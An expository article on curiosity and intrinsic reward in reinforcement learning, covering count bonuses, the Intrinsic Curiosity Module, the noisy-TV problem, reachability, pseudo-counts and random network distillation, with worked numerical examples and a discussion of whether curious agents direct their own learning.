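# Curiosity and Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning: Do Such Agents Direct Their Own Learning?

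## Intrinsic reward and the question of who directs the learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number (the reward) that grades the result, and changes so as to get higher numbers later. Usually the reward measures success at a chosen task, such as winning a game. Since about 1990 researchers have also built programs that earn reward for encountering what they failed to predict, reaching places they have not been, improving their own predictions, or gaining influence over their surroundings. The field calls this intrinsic motivation or, more loosely, curiosity. Its main practical use is exploration, because it gives a program something to pursue when the task offers no guidance. It also means that the program's own state helps determine what it seeks, and so what it learns from.

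### The reinforcement-learning loop

The agent is the program being trained, and its environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action, and gets back a reward and a new observation. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and in modern systems this is usually a neural network. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make actions that led to reward more likely. The changed policy produces different actions and therefore different experience.

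In the standard formulation, the algorithm maximises the expected sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2023, *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*). The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so distant rewards count for less.

Suppose an agent has to cross a marsh by a hidden path of twenty steps. At each step it can move north, south, east or west. One of the four moves keeps it on the path, and the other three drop it in the marsh and send it back to the start. A coin at the end of the path is worth 1 point, and nothing else gives any reward. The agent observes only which square it is on.

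One common algorithm, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward that follows from taking action a in square s. All the estimates start at zero. After each move the algorithm shifts the relevant estimate part of the way towards what just happened:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, ·)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the square just reached, "max" is the best estimate available from that square, and α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the estimate for the final move rises from 0 to 0.5 the first time the agent reaches the coin. The next time the agent arrives at the square before the coin, the estimate for the move that brought it there rises from 0 to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, because the best estimate from that square is now 0.5. As the agent reaches the coin more often, the value spreads back along the path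 to the start, and an agent that follows the highest estimate walks straight across.

All of this depends on the agent finding the coin once. On a path of five steps, random moves find it about once in 4⁵ = 1,024 attempts, which a computer can run almost instantly. On a path of twenty steps, they find it about once in 4²⁰ (roughly 1.1 trillion) attempts. At a thousand attempts a second, the average wait is about 35 years. Until then every reward and estimate is zero, so the update rule keeps replacing zero with zero, and the policy does not improve however many attempts the agent makes.

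This is the problem of sparse reward, in which extrinsic reward is so rare that random actions seldom find it. The usual real example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player moves between rooms, collecting keys and other objects. The player scores only by finding an object or reaching a room's exit, each of which takes a long run of correct moves. Aubret and colleagues report that a standard deep Q-network, the neural-network version of the algorithm above, scores close to zero on the game.

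Designers can try to fill the gap by hand, with small rewards for getting closer to the goal. Aubret and colleagues point out that such rewards often produce behaviour nobody intended and usually require expert knowledge of the task. In navigation this need for knowledge is almost circular, because a reward for getting closer depends on the length of the shortest route, and anyone who can compute that route has already solved the problem.

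### Adding a second reward

An extrinsic reward is a score for the task that the designers want done. An intrinsic reward is a score computed from the agent's own predictions, memory or options, whatever the task. The usual way to combine them is a weighted sum:

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

The agent's designers set β, a number in the training code, commonly by trying several values and keeping the one that works best. If β is zero, the agent is an ordinary reinforcement learner, but if β is very large, it may keep exploring after it has found the coin because reaching new places gives more reward. Researchers sometimes drop the extrinsic term to see what curiosity does by itself. When a program adjusts β during training, it follows a rule that the designers also wrote.

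A simple intrinsic reward is 1/N(s), where N(s) counts the agent's visits to square s. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it reaches any square on the path and ½ the second time. The reward for the marsh, into which the agent keeps falling, soon drops to almost nothing. The estimates along the path stop being zero long before the agent finds the coin. An agent that always walked back to the farthest square it had reached, and guessed at random from there, would need about sixty attempts on average, compared with a trillion for random moves. A real agent would be less systematic, but the comparison shows why a reward with no connection to the coin can help the agent find it.

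The roboticists Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, distinguish intrinsic motives from internal ones using the example of a child doing homework. A child who works to avoid punishment by its parents has an external and extrinsic motive. A child who works because it has decided that good marks will lead to a good job has an internal motive, but the motive is still extrinsic because the homework is a means to something else. Only the child who works because it enjoys the mathematics has an intrinsic motive. By the same reasoning, a robot rewarded for keeping its battery charged has an extrinsic motive, even if a sensor inside the robot generates the reward signal, because the reward depends on that sensor measuring energy in particular. A reward for surprising readings is intrinsic because it applies to any sensor, whatever that sensor measures.

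Intrinsic and extrinsic reward also differ in a way that matters more for the question of who directs the learning. Aubret and colleagues describe extrinsic reward as a static function of the environment, so the coin is worth 1 however often the agent has taken it. Intrinsic reward depends on the agent's history, which is why square seven is worth a great deal on Monday and very little on Friday even though neither the marsh nor the code has changed.

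### From animal curiosity to curious programs

The vocabulary of intrinsic motivation comes from psychology. A leading account of motivation in the mid-twentieth century was Clark Hull's drive theory, in which behaviour serves to reduce a bodily deficit such as hunger or pain. This theory did not explain exploration well. Rats preferred complicated mazes to simple ones, and Harry Harlow's monkeys worked at mechanical puzzles without any food reward. Berlyne (1966), in *Curiosity and Exploration*, recalled that researchers had largely ignored such behaviour until about fifteen years earlier, and that the first demonstrations of how common and strong it was unsettled existing theories.

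Some psychologists responded by adding a drive to explore and a drive to manipulate to the list. Robert White objected in 1959 that exploration does not behave like a drive, because it does not restore a bodily balance as eating does. He proposed instead that animals and people seek "effectance", the ability to have effects on their surroundings. Daniel Berlyne had observed that the most rewarding situations lie between the familiar and the completely new. In 1965 he grouped novelty, surprisingness, incongruity and complexity together as "collative" properties, meaning that each depends on comparing one piece of information with another. Novelty, for example, depends on a comparison with memory, and surprisingness on a comparison with an expectation. He also remarked that information theory could describe all of these properties. In hindsight, this made the idea usable by engineers, because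 a programmer can write down the gap between an expectation and an event but has no obvious way to write down enjoyment.

Jürgen Schmidhuber (2010) dates his first system with intrinsic reward to 1990, when he was working as a computer scientist in Munich. One network, the controller, picked the actions, and a second, the world model, learned to predict what the controller would observe next. The controller earned reward in proportion to the world model's errors. As the model improved in some part of the environment, its errors and the reward there shrank, and the controller moved on, which Schmidhuber called boredom.

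In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) described a flaw in his own scheme. If part of the environment is random, the model's predictions there never become good, so the controller keeps collecting reward where it has nothing left to learn. To fix this, he added a module that estimated how reliable the model's predictions were, and rewarded the controller for changes in that estimate. He summed this reward and any external reward without weighting them (in effect, β = 1).

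He tested the system in a two-dimensional world of 100 states, some of which reacted predictably and some at random. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster under the curious controller than under random search, because the controller concentrated on states where the model could still improve. The test was small, the tenfold figure is the best case, and random search is a weak baseline. Still, the paper's conclusion describes the method as a general strategy for "learning to select training examples", useful for any kind of learning system.

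Over the next fifteen years roboticists and computer scientists built many such systems, each with its own idea of what intrinsic motivation was. Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is intrinsic motivation?*, tried to put them in order. They argued that the psychologists' accounts, read as instructions for a reinforcement learner, were too loose to implement and sometimes inconsistent, and they offered a formal typology in their place. Their later paper, *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, sets it out in three classes:

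- Knowledge-based rewards compare what the agent expected with what it then observed. The simplest is a constant times the prediction error.
- Competence-based rewards compare a goal that the agent set for itself with how close it came. This is White's idea in computational form, and Oudeyer and Kaplan noted that hardly anyone had tried it.
- Morphological rewards look only at the pattern of signals arriving at one moment, for instance whether many sensors change together, and make no use of what the agent has learned.

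The typology also includes a reward for familiarity, the constant *divided* by the prediction error, which would keep an agent where nothing new happens. Oudeyer and Kaplan count this reward as intrinsic too, which seems right on their definition. An intrinsic reward therefore makes an agent explore only if its formula rewards exploration.

The formulas that do favour it fall roughly into four families. *Merits of Curiosity*, a 2025 simulation study by Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, compares a representative of each. An agent receives surprise rewards for outcomes to which its world model assigned a low probability, and novelty rewards for reaching states it has seldom visited. Learning rewards are larger the more its predictions or skills improve, or the more an observation changes its beliefs. It receives control rewards for being where its actions can bring about many different and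 predictable results.

Aubret and colleagues complain that the literature often uses "surprise" and "novelty" interchangeably, and they know of no agreed definition of novelty. The two differ, though. If an agent opens a familiar door expecting the garden and finds a familiar kitchen, the event is surprising even though the place is not novel.

### Does a curious agent direct its own learning?

Proposals to restrict AI often forbid systems that improve themselves without human approval. A curious agent selects the experience that changes it, even if it doesn't rewrite its own code. Such learning is machine-directed if the system, not its operator, determines what experience it trains on. The operator here is the person or organisation that trains or runs the system and can approve or stop what it does.

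There is a fairly direct case that a curious agent directs its own learning. When people train a program to recognise photographs, they normally collect the photographs beforehand, and somebody could in principle look through them. A curious agent's examples do not exist until it acts, and nobody approves them one by one. Because the reward shifts as the agent learns, even an operator who has read the reward formula cannot list in advance what the agent will seek out. Schmidhuber's own description, learning to select training examples, comes close to a definition of machine-directed learning.

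Yet people wrote the formula and chose β, the learning algorithm, the environment and the length of the run, and they can switch the agent off. Some formulas require them to choose even more. One version of Berlyne's idea rewards prediction errors close to an ideal intermediate size, and Oudeyer and Kaplan list as a drawback that "the human engineer" must set that size by intuition. On this view, the agent carries out a search that its designers specified, much as a sorting program selects which items to swap by following rules its programmers wrote.

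Even an agent with no curiosity produces its own experience, which makes the question harder. The agent in the marsh did so when it moved at random and was rewarded only for the coin. If producing the experience is enough, then every reinforcement learner that acts for itself during training directs its own learning, including one that plays a board game for points, and curiosity makes no difference. If it is not enough, something else must set the curious agent apart. An obvious candidate is that it is rewarded for changes in itself. That description fits a reward for improved predictions very well, a count of visited squares less well, and a reward for having many options hardly at all, so the four families may not share one answer.

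The word "improve" is ambiguous too. In Schmidhuber's experiment, the agent improved a model of 100 states, and no task depended on that model. An agent can become much better at predicting a marsh without becoming better at anything its operator wanted or a regulator would worry about. "Approval" is also ambiguous. An operator who starts a run with a curiosity bonus has approved something, but it could be the formula, each experience the formula leads to, or whatever the agent can do by the end.

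## Rewarding an agent for what it fails to predict

Schmidhuber's first curious controller was rewarded for prediction error, which is easy to compute in a small world of numbered states. Prediction error is much harder to use when the agent sees through a camera, because the world model then has to predict every pixel of the next image. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No practical model can predict where each leaf will be, so the error stays high and the agent keeps collecting reward for watching the leaves.

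### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Pathak and colleagues had the agent predict a short description of the next image instead of the image itself. They wanted the description to cover things the agent controls, and also things that can affect it even though it doesn't control them, such as a car with another driver. Leaves do neither, so the description should leave them out. Writing such a description by hand for every environment would take a lot of work, so their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) learns one from the agent's own actions. It consists of neural networks that train while the agent explores:

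- The encoder, φ, turns an observation s into a list of 288 numbers, or features.
- The inverse model takes the features from before and after an action and guesses which action the agent took.
- The forward model takes the features from before an action, plus the action itself, and predicts the features that will follow.

The encoder trains together with the inverse model, so it learns features that help the inverse model predict the agent's action. When the agent turns left, the whole scene shifts to the right, so a feature that records the shift helps the inverse model predict "left". The positions of the leaves don't help it predict any action, so training doesn't push the encoder to record them.

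The forward model is the agent's world model, and its error supplies the reward:

intrinsic reward = (η / 2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ(s′) is the list of features after the action, and φ̂(s′) is the forward model's prediction of that list. The double bars and the small 2 denote the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. The constant η scales the reward. Pathak and colleagues added this reward directly to the extrinsic one, so η has the same role as β in the weighted sum.

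Suppose a module has two features instead of 288, and an agent steps through a doorway for the first time. The forward model predicts the features (1, 2), but the encoder produces (4, 6) from the actual view of the new room. The differences are 3 and 4, so the sum of their squares is 9 + 16 = 25. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), which uses ICM as a point of comparison, sets η to 0.01. The reward is η/2 times the sum, so the agent earns 0.005 × 25 = 0.125.

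The forward model then trains on what happened. If each round of training halves both differences, the reward for the doorway falls by three quarters every time:

| Visit | Differences | Sum of squares | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 4 | 25 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 1.5 and 2 | 6.25 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 0.75 and 1 | 1.56 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.375 and 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.002 |

By the fourth visit, the reward for reaching the doorway is a sixty-fourth of what it was at first, and almost any unfamiliar corridor gives the agent more. In practice the reward falls less regularly, partly because the encoder is still learning too, which keeps changing the features the forward model has to predict.

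The designers don't tell the agent that doorways are interesting, but they do choose the task from which it learns its features, guessing actions, and this limits what can surprise it. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) pointed out that these features may omit important things that the agent cannot immediately affect. They could easily omit another driver's car, since an inverse model seldom needs information about that car to infer whether the agent turned left.

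### Doom and Mario

Pathak and colleagues first tested the module in VizDoom, a research platform based on the shooting game *Doom*. The agent had to find a vest somewhere in nine rooms joined by corridors. It got 1 point for finding the vest and no other points, and each attempt lasted at most 2,100 steps. The researchers compared a standard learning algorithm, A3C, with and without the curiosity reward.

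Curiosity made learning much faster when the agent started at random places, some of them close to the vest. When it always started in a room 270 steps away by the best route, A3C alone scored 0% and the curious agent scored 100%. From a room 350 steps away, A3C alone never succeeded, while the curious agent scored perfectly in 66% of runs, presumably two out of three, since the researchers ran each setting three times. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting raw pixels reached the vest from the 270-step room but never from the 350-step one.

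To test whether any extra reward would get an agent out of its starting room, the researchers replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers drawn from several distributions. None of those agents found the vest. In another test, they covered 40% of the image with white noise. The ICM agent still got a perfect score from the 270-step start, but the pixel-predicting agent, which had solved the same task without noise, did much worse. This is good evidence that the encoder can ignore such noise, but the test covered only noise that the agent couldn't affect, which is the case the encoder was designed for.

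With no extrinsic reward, the VizDoom agent learned to follow corridors instead of bumping into walls, and it often crossed the whole map. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent with only the curiosity reward got through more than 30% of the first level. It learned to dodge and kill enemies without being rewarded for either. Its progress stopped at a pit 38% of the way through, which takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. The agent kept falling in, and because prediction error rewards only events that the agent has already experienced, nothing in the reward indicated that the level continued beyond the pit.

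The researchers then moved the agent to other levels. On Level 3, which looks similar to Level 1, it covered an average distance of 319 without further training, compared with 42 for an agent that had trained on Level 3 alone for a long time. Further curiosity training on Level 3 reduced the first agent's distance to 97.5. It had reached a point that it couldn't get past, and everything before that point had become predictable, so the reward dropped almost to zero and the policy slowly deteriorated. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom, although a bored person can normally still do what they could do before.

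The policy from Level 1 barely worked at first on Level 2, which takes place at night, and its average distance was 32. More curiosity training on Level 2 raised this to 466, compared with 400 for an agent trained from scratch on Level 2 for the same number of iterations. So an agent can use what it learned through curiosity in a new environment. Whether more curiosity training then improves or harms the policy depends on how much the agent still has to learn there.

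### Fifty-four environments without a score

A year after the Mario experiment, Burda and colleagues, including Pathak, tested how far curiosity could go alone. They removed the extrinsic reward from 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a two-player version of *Pong*, two simulated robot tasks and two 3D mazes. They recorded the game scores to measure how well the agents played, but never gave the agents those scores as reward.

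Burda and colleagues also removed the signal that normally marks the end of an episode, beyond which a learning algorithm counts no reward. Since a prediction error can never be negative, an agent that gets this signal has a reason to stay alive that is unrelated to curiosity, because a longer life gives it more rewards to add up. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, a reward of 1 for every step survived is enough to get a high score. The signal would therefore have leaked information about the real objective. They let the rewards continue across the restart instead, so losing the last life became one more transition between two observations.

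The study's main comparison was between four ways of describing an image to the forward model. Burda and colleagues wanted features that are compact (few enough to predict), sufficient (nothing important is missing) and stable (the target doesn't move while the model learns). No option had all of these for certain:

- Raw pixels leave nothing out and never change, but there are a great many of them.
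- Random features come from an untrained network whose random weights the researchers froze. They are stable, but may lose important information.
- A variational autoencoder learns to compress an image into a short code from which it can rebuild the image. Its code keeps most of the information, including some that is irrelevant, and changes as it trains.
- Inverse-dynamics features are those of Pathak's module. They are compact, but they also change during training and may leave things out.

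Pixels did badly everywhere. The autoencoder's features were somewhat unstable and did no better than inverse-dynamics or random features. Inverse-dynamics features gave a higher game score than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and random features did so in 70%. (A caption in the study's appendix gives about 71% and 67% for most of training.) Inverse-dynamics features beat random ones in only 55% of the games. Burda and colleagues were surprised that random features, which come from an untrained network, did so well, and suggested that popular video games may be visually simpler than researchers had assumed. Learned features had an advantage when a Mario agent moved to a level with a different colour scheme, where random features did not transfer.

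Most score curves rose during training, and in some games the agents scored about as well as agents trained on the score. The Mario agent, trained on 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Other agents learned to make a simulated four-legged robot do something like walking and to hit two balls with a simulated paddle.

Beating random play is a weak test, though, and in games such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, curious agents could do worse than random ones. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, Aubret and colleagues list scores of about 160 to 450 for this study's prediction-error agents and 8,152 for an agent using random network distillation, a bonus for unfamiliar states. However, the agent with the bonus trained for more than twice as many steps.

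An agent rewarded only for what it fails to predict can still raise its game score. Burda and colleagues suggest this is because designers lay out games so that exploring and making progress usually go together. In *Breakout*, the more bricks the ball knocks out, the more complicated the remaining pattern gets, so an agent that seeks unpredictable patterns also collects points. In *Pong*, however, the agent's score levelled off while its episodes kept getting longer, because it was maximising the number of bounces. When the researchers let curious agents control both paddles, the rallies eventually got so long that the Atari emulator stopped responding properly and began to cycle through background colours.

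The explanation is plausible, and it limits what the result shows about agents that direct their own learning. A Mario agent chooses its experience in the sense that nobody picks its next jump, but the game's designers had already put easy obstacles before hard ones and given the player little to do except go forward. In an environment without that structure, an agent with the same reward might learn much less that anybody would count as skill.

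Curiosity was more clearly useful when the task had a reward that was hard to find. In a nine-room maze with a single point at the far end, agents without curiosity never reached the goal, while agents with it typically learned to reach it every time. On five Atari games with sparse rewards, adding a small curiosity bonus improved the average score in four, but the differences were not large, according to the study's appendix, and the researchers had not tuned the bonus.

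### Why the agents avoided dying

Burda and colleagues noticed that their agents tried to stay alive even without the end-of-episode signal. They reasoned that death sends the agent back to the start of the game, which it has seen many times and can predict well. In *Breakout*, losing the last life replaces a complicated arrangement of bricks with the usual full wall. The forward model makes almost no error there, so the agent earns almost no reward until it reaches something less familiar.

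Pathak's group had given a similar explanation for why Mario learned to dodge enemies, but their agents' episodes ended in the usual way. The later study removed the end-of-episode signal, so its agents could not have been avoiding death simply to keep collecting rewards.

The agents' aversion to dying depends on what comes after death. Burda and colleagues write that, to these agents, death is "to be avoided only if it is boring". By the same logic, if each death led to a new level, the reward should make the agent seek death out. The reward contains no term for survival, and the aversion to restarting grows only as the starting area becomes familiar.

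### The noisy television

An agent that earns reward for its errors can keep earning it from randomness that it can never learn to predict, a weakness Schmidhuber had already identified in 1991. Suppose the doorway example also contains a television whose picture changes one feature to either 5 or −5, with equal probability, every time the agent looks. The forward model cannot predict which value will appear. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0, which is always wrong by 5, so the squared error is 25 and the reward is 0.125, the same as for the new doorway on the first visit. The doorway's reward falls to 0.031 on the second visit, but the television's stays at 0.125 however often the agent looks.

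An agent rewarded for prediction error is drawn to randomness that it can never learn to predict. This is called the noisy-TV problem, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes it as a confusion between two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data and shrinks as the agent collects more, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world and remains no matter how much data the agent collects. The agent can't tell from a single prediction error which kind caused it.

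*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a grid world in which only half of the grid has learnable transitions. In the other half, every visit produces a new pattern of 200 pixels, each on or off at random. The best a model can do there is predict 0.5 for every pixel, which leaves an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, however long it trains.

ICM is partly protected from noise because its encoder isn't trained to record noise that the agent doesn't influence. This protection fails if the agent has a remote control that switches a screen between random pictures. To predict that the agent pressed the button, the inverse model needs features that register a change of picture, so the encoder's features end up including information about the random pictures.

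Burda and colleagues had not seen the problem in their games, so they created it by putting a television in the nine-room maze and giving the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both inverse-dynamics and random features. With an extrinsic reward elsewhere in the maze, some agents did eventually learn to reach the goal consistently if the run lasted long enough. The researchers added that prediction errors also persist in a world that isn't truly random if the model is too weak to learn a pattern or the agent cannot observe what causes it.

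### Rewarding effort instead of surprise

In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) proposed giving the agent a bonus only for observations that take it several steps to reach from anything it remembers. A new television picture is one button press away from the old one, so the agent should get no bonus for it, however unpredictable it is.

The agent keeps a memory of up to 200 observations, which it empties at the start of each episode. A neural network compares the current observation with each one in memory and estimates whether the agent could get from one to the other within a few steps. The researchers trained this network on pairs of observations from the agent's own experience, labeling pairs that occurred close together in time as "near" and pairs much further apart as "far".

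The estimates are combined into a similarity score C between 0 and 1, and the bonus in the maze experiments was 0.03 × (0.5 − C). The bonus is therefore −0.012 for an observation that is probably near something in memory (C = 0.9) and 0.012 for one that is probably far from everything in memory (C = 0.1). The agent adds the second observation to memory.

Savinov and colleagues compared this with ICM in 3D mazes whose layout and wall textures changed every episode. The agents got 10 points each time they reached a goal, which was always in a different room from the starting point. In a separate test without extrinsic reward, the researchers measured how much of the maze the agents covered. All the agents used PPO, the same standard algorithm as in Burda's study. For comparison, the researchers included an "oracle" agent that got a bonus for every new square of the map it reached, calculated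 from its true coordinates.

| Agent | Goal score | Goal score with a random TV (five versions) | Area covered without reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 8.6 | 6.1 to 8.7 | 191 |
| PPO with ICM | 11.2 | 3.8 to 6.0 | 72 |
| PPO with reachability | 24.7 | 7.4 to 13.8 | 475 |
| The same, with the comparison network retrained as the agent explores | 40.5 | 12.5 to 26.0 | 472 |
| PPO with oracle | 54.3 | 35.4 to 36.3 | 796 |

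With no extrinsic reward, PPO alone has nothing to learn from and moves more or less at random, yet it covered more than twice as much ground as the ICM agent, whose coverage was only 72. No television had been added to these mazes, but one of the standard actions is to fire a gun, which changes the picture in ways that are hard to predict. The ICM agent had learned to keep firing until it ran out of ammunition. When the researchers removed the firing action, its coverage rose only to 87. From the videos, they suspected that it now stayed close to walls with varied textures, where a small turn changes the whole view.

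Pathak's curious agent, by contrast, crossed the whole VizDoom map with no extrinsic reward. A faulty copy of ICM is unlikely to explain the difference, because Savinov and colleagues reproduced the earlier success at finding the goal in VizDoom. More likely, the forward model had a chance to learn the VizDoom map because it stayed the same, while the new mazes kept changing and included a gun.

In the television tests, a quarter of the agent's view showed random images or noise, which in some versions changed only when the agent pressed a button. ICM scored below plain PPO in all five versions. The reachability agents did better than both but lost a good part of their advantage. The television's attraction cannot explain all of this loss, because the oracle's score also fell by about a third, and its bonus doesn't depend on the picture. Covering a quarter of the view probably makes a maze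 harder to navigate.

Reachability is thus an improvement, although its inventors ran the tests. But training with it took 1.84 times as long as with plain PPO, compared with 1.09 times for ICM, and the designers have to decide how many steps count as "far". Other researchers have dealt with the television by rewarding learning progress or information gain, so that the agent gets no reward once it has stopped learning.

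### Robots that learned skills and lost them

When ICM's reward ran out on Mario's third level, the policy got worse. In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) found that a robot trained with a curiosity reward can lose its skills even while it still receives that reward.

The experiments used two simulated robots: an arm with two cubes in front of it and a small humanoid with 20 joints. Both received precise measurements, such as joint angles, instead of images, so the prediction error could be computed without learned features. The policy trained for 100,000 episodes with this error, scaled to at most 1, as its only reward. The arm's episodes lasted 20 seconds each, or about 23 days of simulated time in total.

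The arm first pushed both cubes around. It learned to push a cube up the sloping side of the bin, which made the cube easier to grasp, and after about 15,000 episodes it was focusing on the red cube and lifting it regularly. Groth and colleagues think that lifting made the arm focus more on the cube, because height was one more thing the world model could mispredict. By 25,000 episodes it could lift the cube without using the slope. From about 40,000 it carried cubes over long distances and out of the workspace, and at around 70,000 it balanced them on their edges and corners. After 80,000 it tried to move both at once.

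The humanoid spent its first 2,000 episodes learning to stay upright, partly because the simulation ended an episode when the robot was about to fall, and longer episodes brought more reward. Burda and colleagues had removed this effect from their experiments. The humanoid then stumbled backwards and forwards, learned to swing its arms for longer steps, and by 40,000 episodes could balance on one foot. Learning to catch itself as it fell backwards led it to sit down. At about 55,000 episodes it returned to walking, now with quick turns and safe backward leaps.

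Each robot had only one behaviour at a time. Once the world model could predict what happens when the arm lifts a cube, lifting earned little reward, and the learning algorithm adjusted the policy towards something else. These adjustments overwrote the network weights that had produced the lifting. Machine-learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It can affect any network whose training data keep shifting, and a curiosity reward is designed to make them shift.

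To remedy this, the researchers saved a copy of the policy every 100 episodes. They then trained a new policy to lift the red cube and let it call on five randomly chosen copies as fixed skills. Copies from between 10,000 and 30,000 episodes sped up learning about as much as a set of helper rewards that engineers had designed for the task. Those copies came from around the period when the curious arm was lifting anyway, so the result depends heavily on which copies a person picks. Groth and colleagues say that automatically identifying which skills are worth keeping is still an open question. Their arm learned to lift without being told to, but the researchers kept the skill and decided what to use it for.

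### What has changed since 2025

These four studies date from 2017 to 2021. Later work has kept the formula but is more critical of it. ICM remains a common baseline. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on its reward but replaces the fixed β with a weight that varies from state to state. A learning rule adjusts this weight according to how well the bonus correlates with extrinsic success. *CURIO* (2026) applies the same kind of prediction error to the internal states of a language model.

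The television also remains a difficulty, and Hou and colleagues call reliable exploration around such noise an open problem. They argue that methods for separating the two sorts of uncertainty need either strong assumptions about the environment or so much data that noise dominates early exploration. They propose rewarding improvement in the model's predictions instead. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) presents the move from rewarding error to rewarding learning progress as a refinement of the original idea, and counts a reward for improvement among the defining features of computational curiosity.

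Prediction error can mislead an agent even without a television or a gun. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) reports experiments in MiniGrid, a simple grid world in which an agent has to cross a row of rooms. ICM kept rewarding the agent for turning on the spot. With three or four rooms, ICM still did better than plain PPO, but with six its advantage had essentially vanished. The same module solved the six-room task when its reward was based on a stand-in for learning progress, so curiosity was still useful at that size, but raw error had become a poor guide.

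The most favourable recent evidence comes from Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026). *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* compares 24 intrinsic rewards using the same system, DreamerV3, which learns a world model and trains its policies on the model's predictions. Each reward affected the world model only through the experience it led the agent to collect. The researchers then trained a separate policy on the task's reward inside that world model and measured how well it did the task.

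Of the 24 rewards, those in the curiosity family performed best overall. The family includes learning progress, disagreement between several models, and random network distillation as well as prediction error, so the result doesn't support prediction error alone. But plain prediction error did especially well in Craftax, a game of gathering resources and crafting tools, where several more elaborate methods gave no benefit. Keller and colleagues suggest that a simpler reward may work when the environment is rich and the features are good. In a standard set of simulated movement tasks, many of the rewards matched the performance of training directly on the task, while the best one in Craftax reached 51% of the performance of direct training.

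## Rewarding an agent for reaching new states

Prediction error can stay high in a place the agent has visited a thousand times, as it does in front of the television. A novelty bonus depends instead on how familiar a state is, whatever the agent predicted on its way there. The simplest version counts visits. The marsh example used a bonus of 1/N(s), but a common alternative falls more slowly:

bonus = β / √N(s)

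With β = 1, the agent receives a bonus of 1 on its first visit to a square, 0.5 on its fourth and 0.1 on its hundredth. A bonus of 1/N(s) would be 0.01 on the hundredth visit.

The bonus uses a square root because, when an agent estimates the average result of an action from N attempts, the likely error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The bonus is therefore large where the agent could still be badly wrong. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier algorithm with a bonus of this form, which counts each action in each state separately. The algorithm has a proven limit on how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy. The paper also cites a proof by Kolter and Ng that a bonus which falls as fast as 1/N cannot give such a guarantee, because the agent explores too little.

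### Counting when images never repeat

The guarantee applies to worlds where the agent repeatedly visits the same states. An agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* sees an image of 210 by 160 pixels, which changes if a skull rolls slightly further along the floor. Almost every image is new, so the count is nearly always zero and the bonus is the same nearly everywhere.

Bellemare and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, replaced the count with a pseudo-count. It relies on a density model, a program that trains on the images seen so far and gives the probability of any particular image. Call that probability ρ before the model trains on the current image, and ρ′ just after. If the model were simply counting, ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the total number of images. Treating these as two equations with two unknowns and solving for N gives the pseudo-count:

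N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the model gives an image a probability of 0.02, which rises to 0.03 after the model trains on the image once. The pseudo-count is 0.02 × 0.97 / 0.01 = 1.94, or about two visits. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196. The smaller rise means the model had little left to learn from the image, so the image counts as familiar.

The researchers tested the formula in *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in line with the real number of crossings, even though the cars were in different positions each time. But it was much smaller than the real number, and it rose slightly while the chicken waited at the start, because the scenes at the start and the far side look partly alike. The density model, which the researchers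 chose, therefore determines which images count as the same place.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a pseudo-count bonus learned within 50 million frames to get through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms. Most earlier agents had scored close to zero. One run consistently reached 6,600 points by 100 million frames. With the bonus, a different algorithm, A3C, failed to score at least 50% better than random play in 10 of 60 Atari games, down from 15 without it.

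A year later, *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) tested whether a better density model leads to better exploration, using PixelCNN, a much stronger model of images. The results on *Montezuma's Revenge* don't clearly show an improvement. Aubret and colleagues list 1,671 points for an agent with PixelCNN and 3,459 for one with the original model, although the two agents also differed in other ways.

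### Random network distillation

Pseudo-counts are difficult to use when an agent plays many copies of a game at once. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, proposed a bonus that needs no density model and no prediction of the future. Random network distillation (RND) works as follows:

1. The researchers create a neural network with random weights, the target, and never train it. It turns each image into a list of numbers.
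2. A second network, the predictor, receives the same image and tries to produce the same list.
3. The agent's intrinsic reward is the squared difference between the two lists.
4. The predictor trains on the images the agent has collected, which makes the difference smaller for those images and for similar ones.

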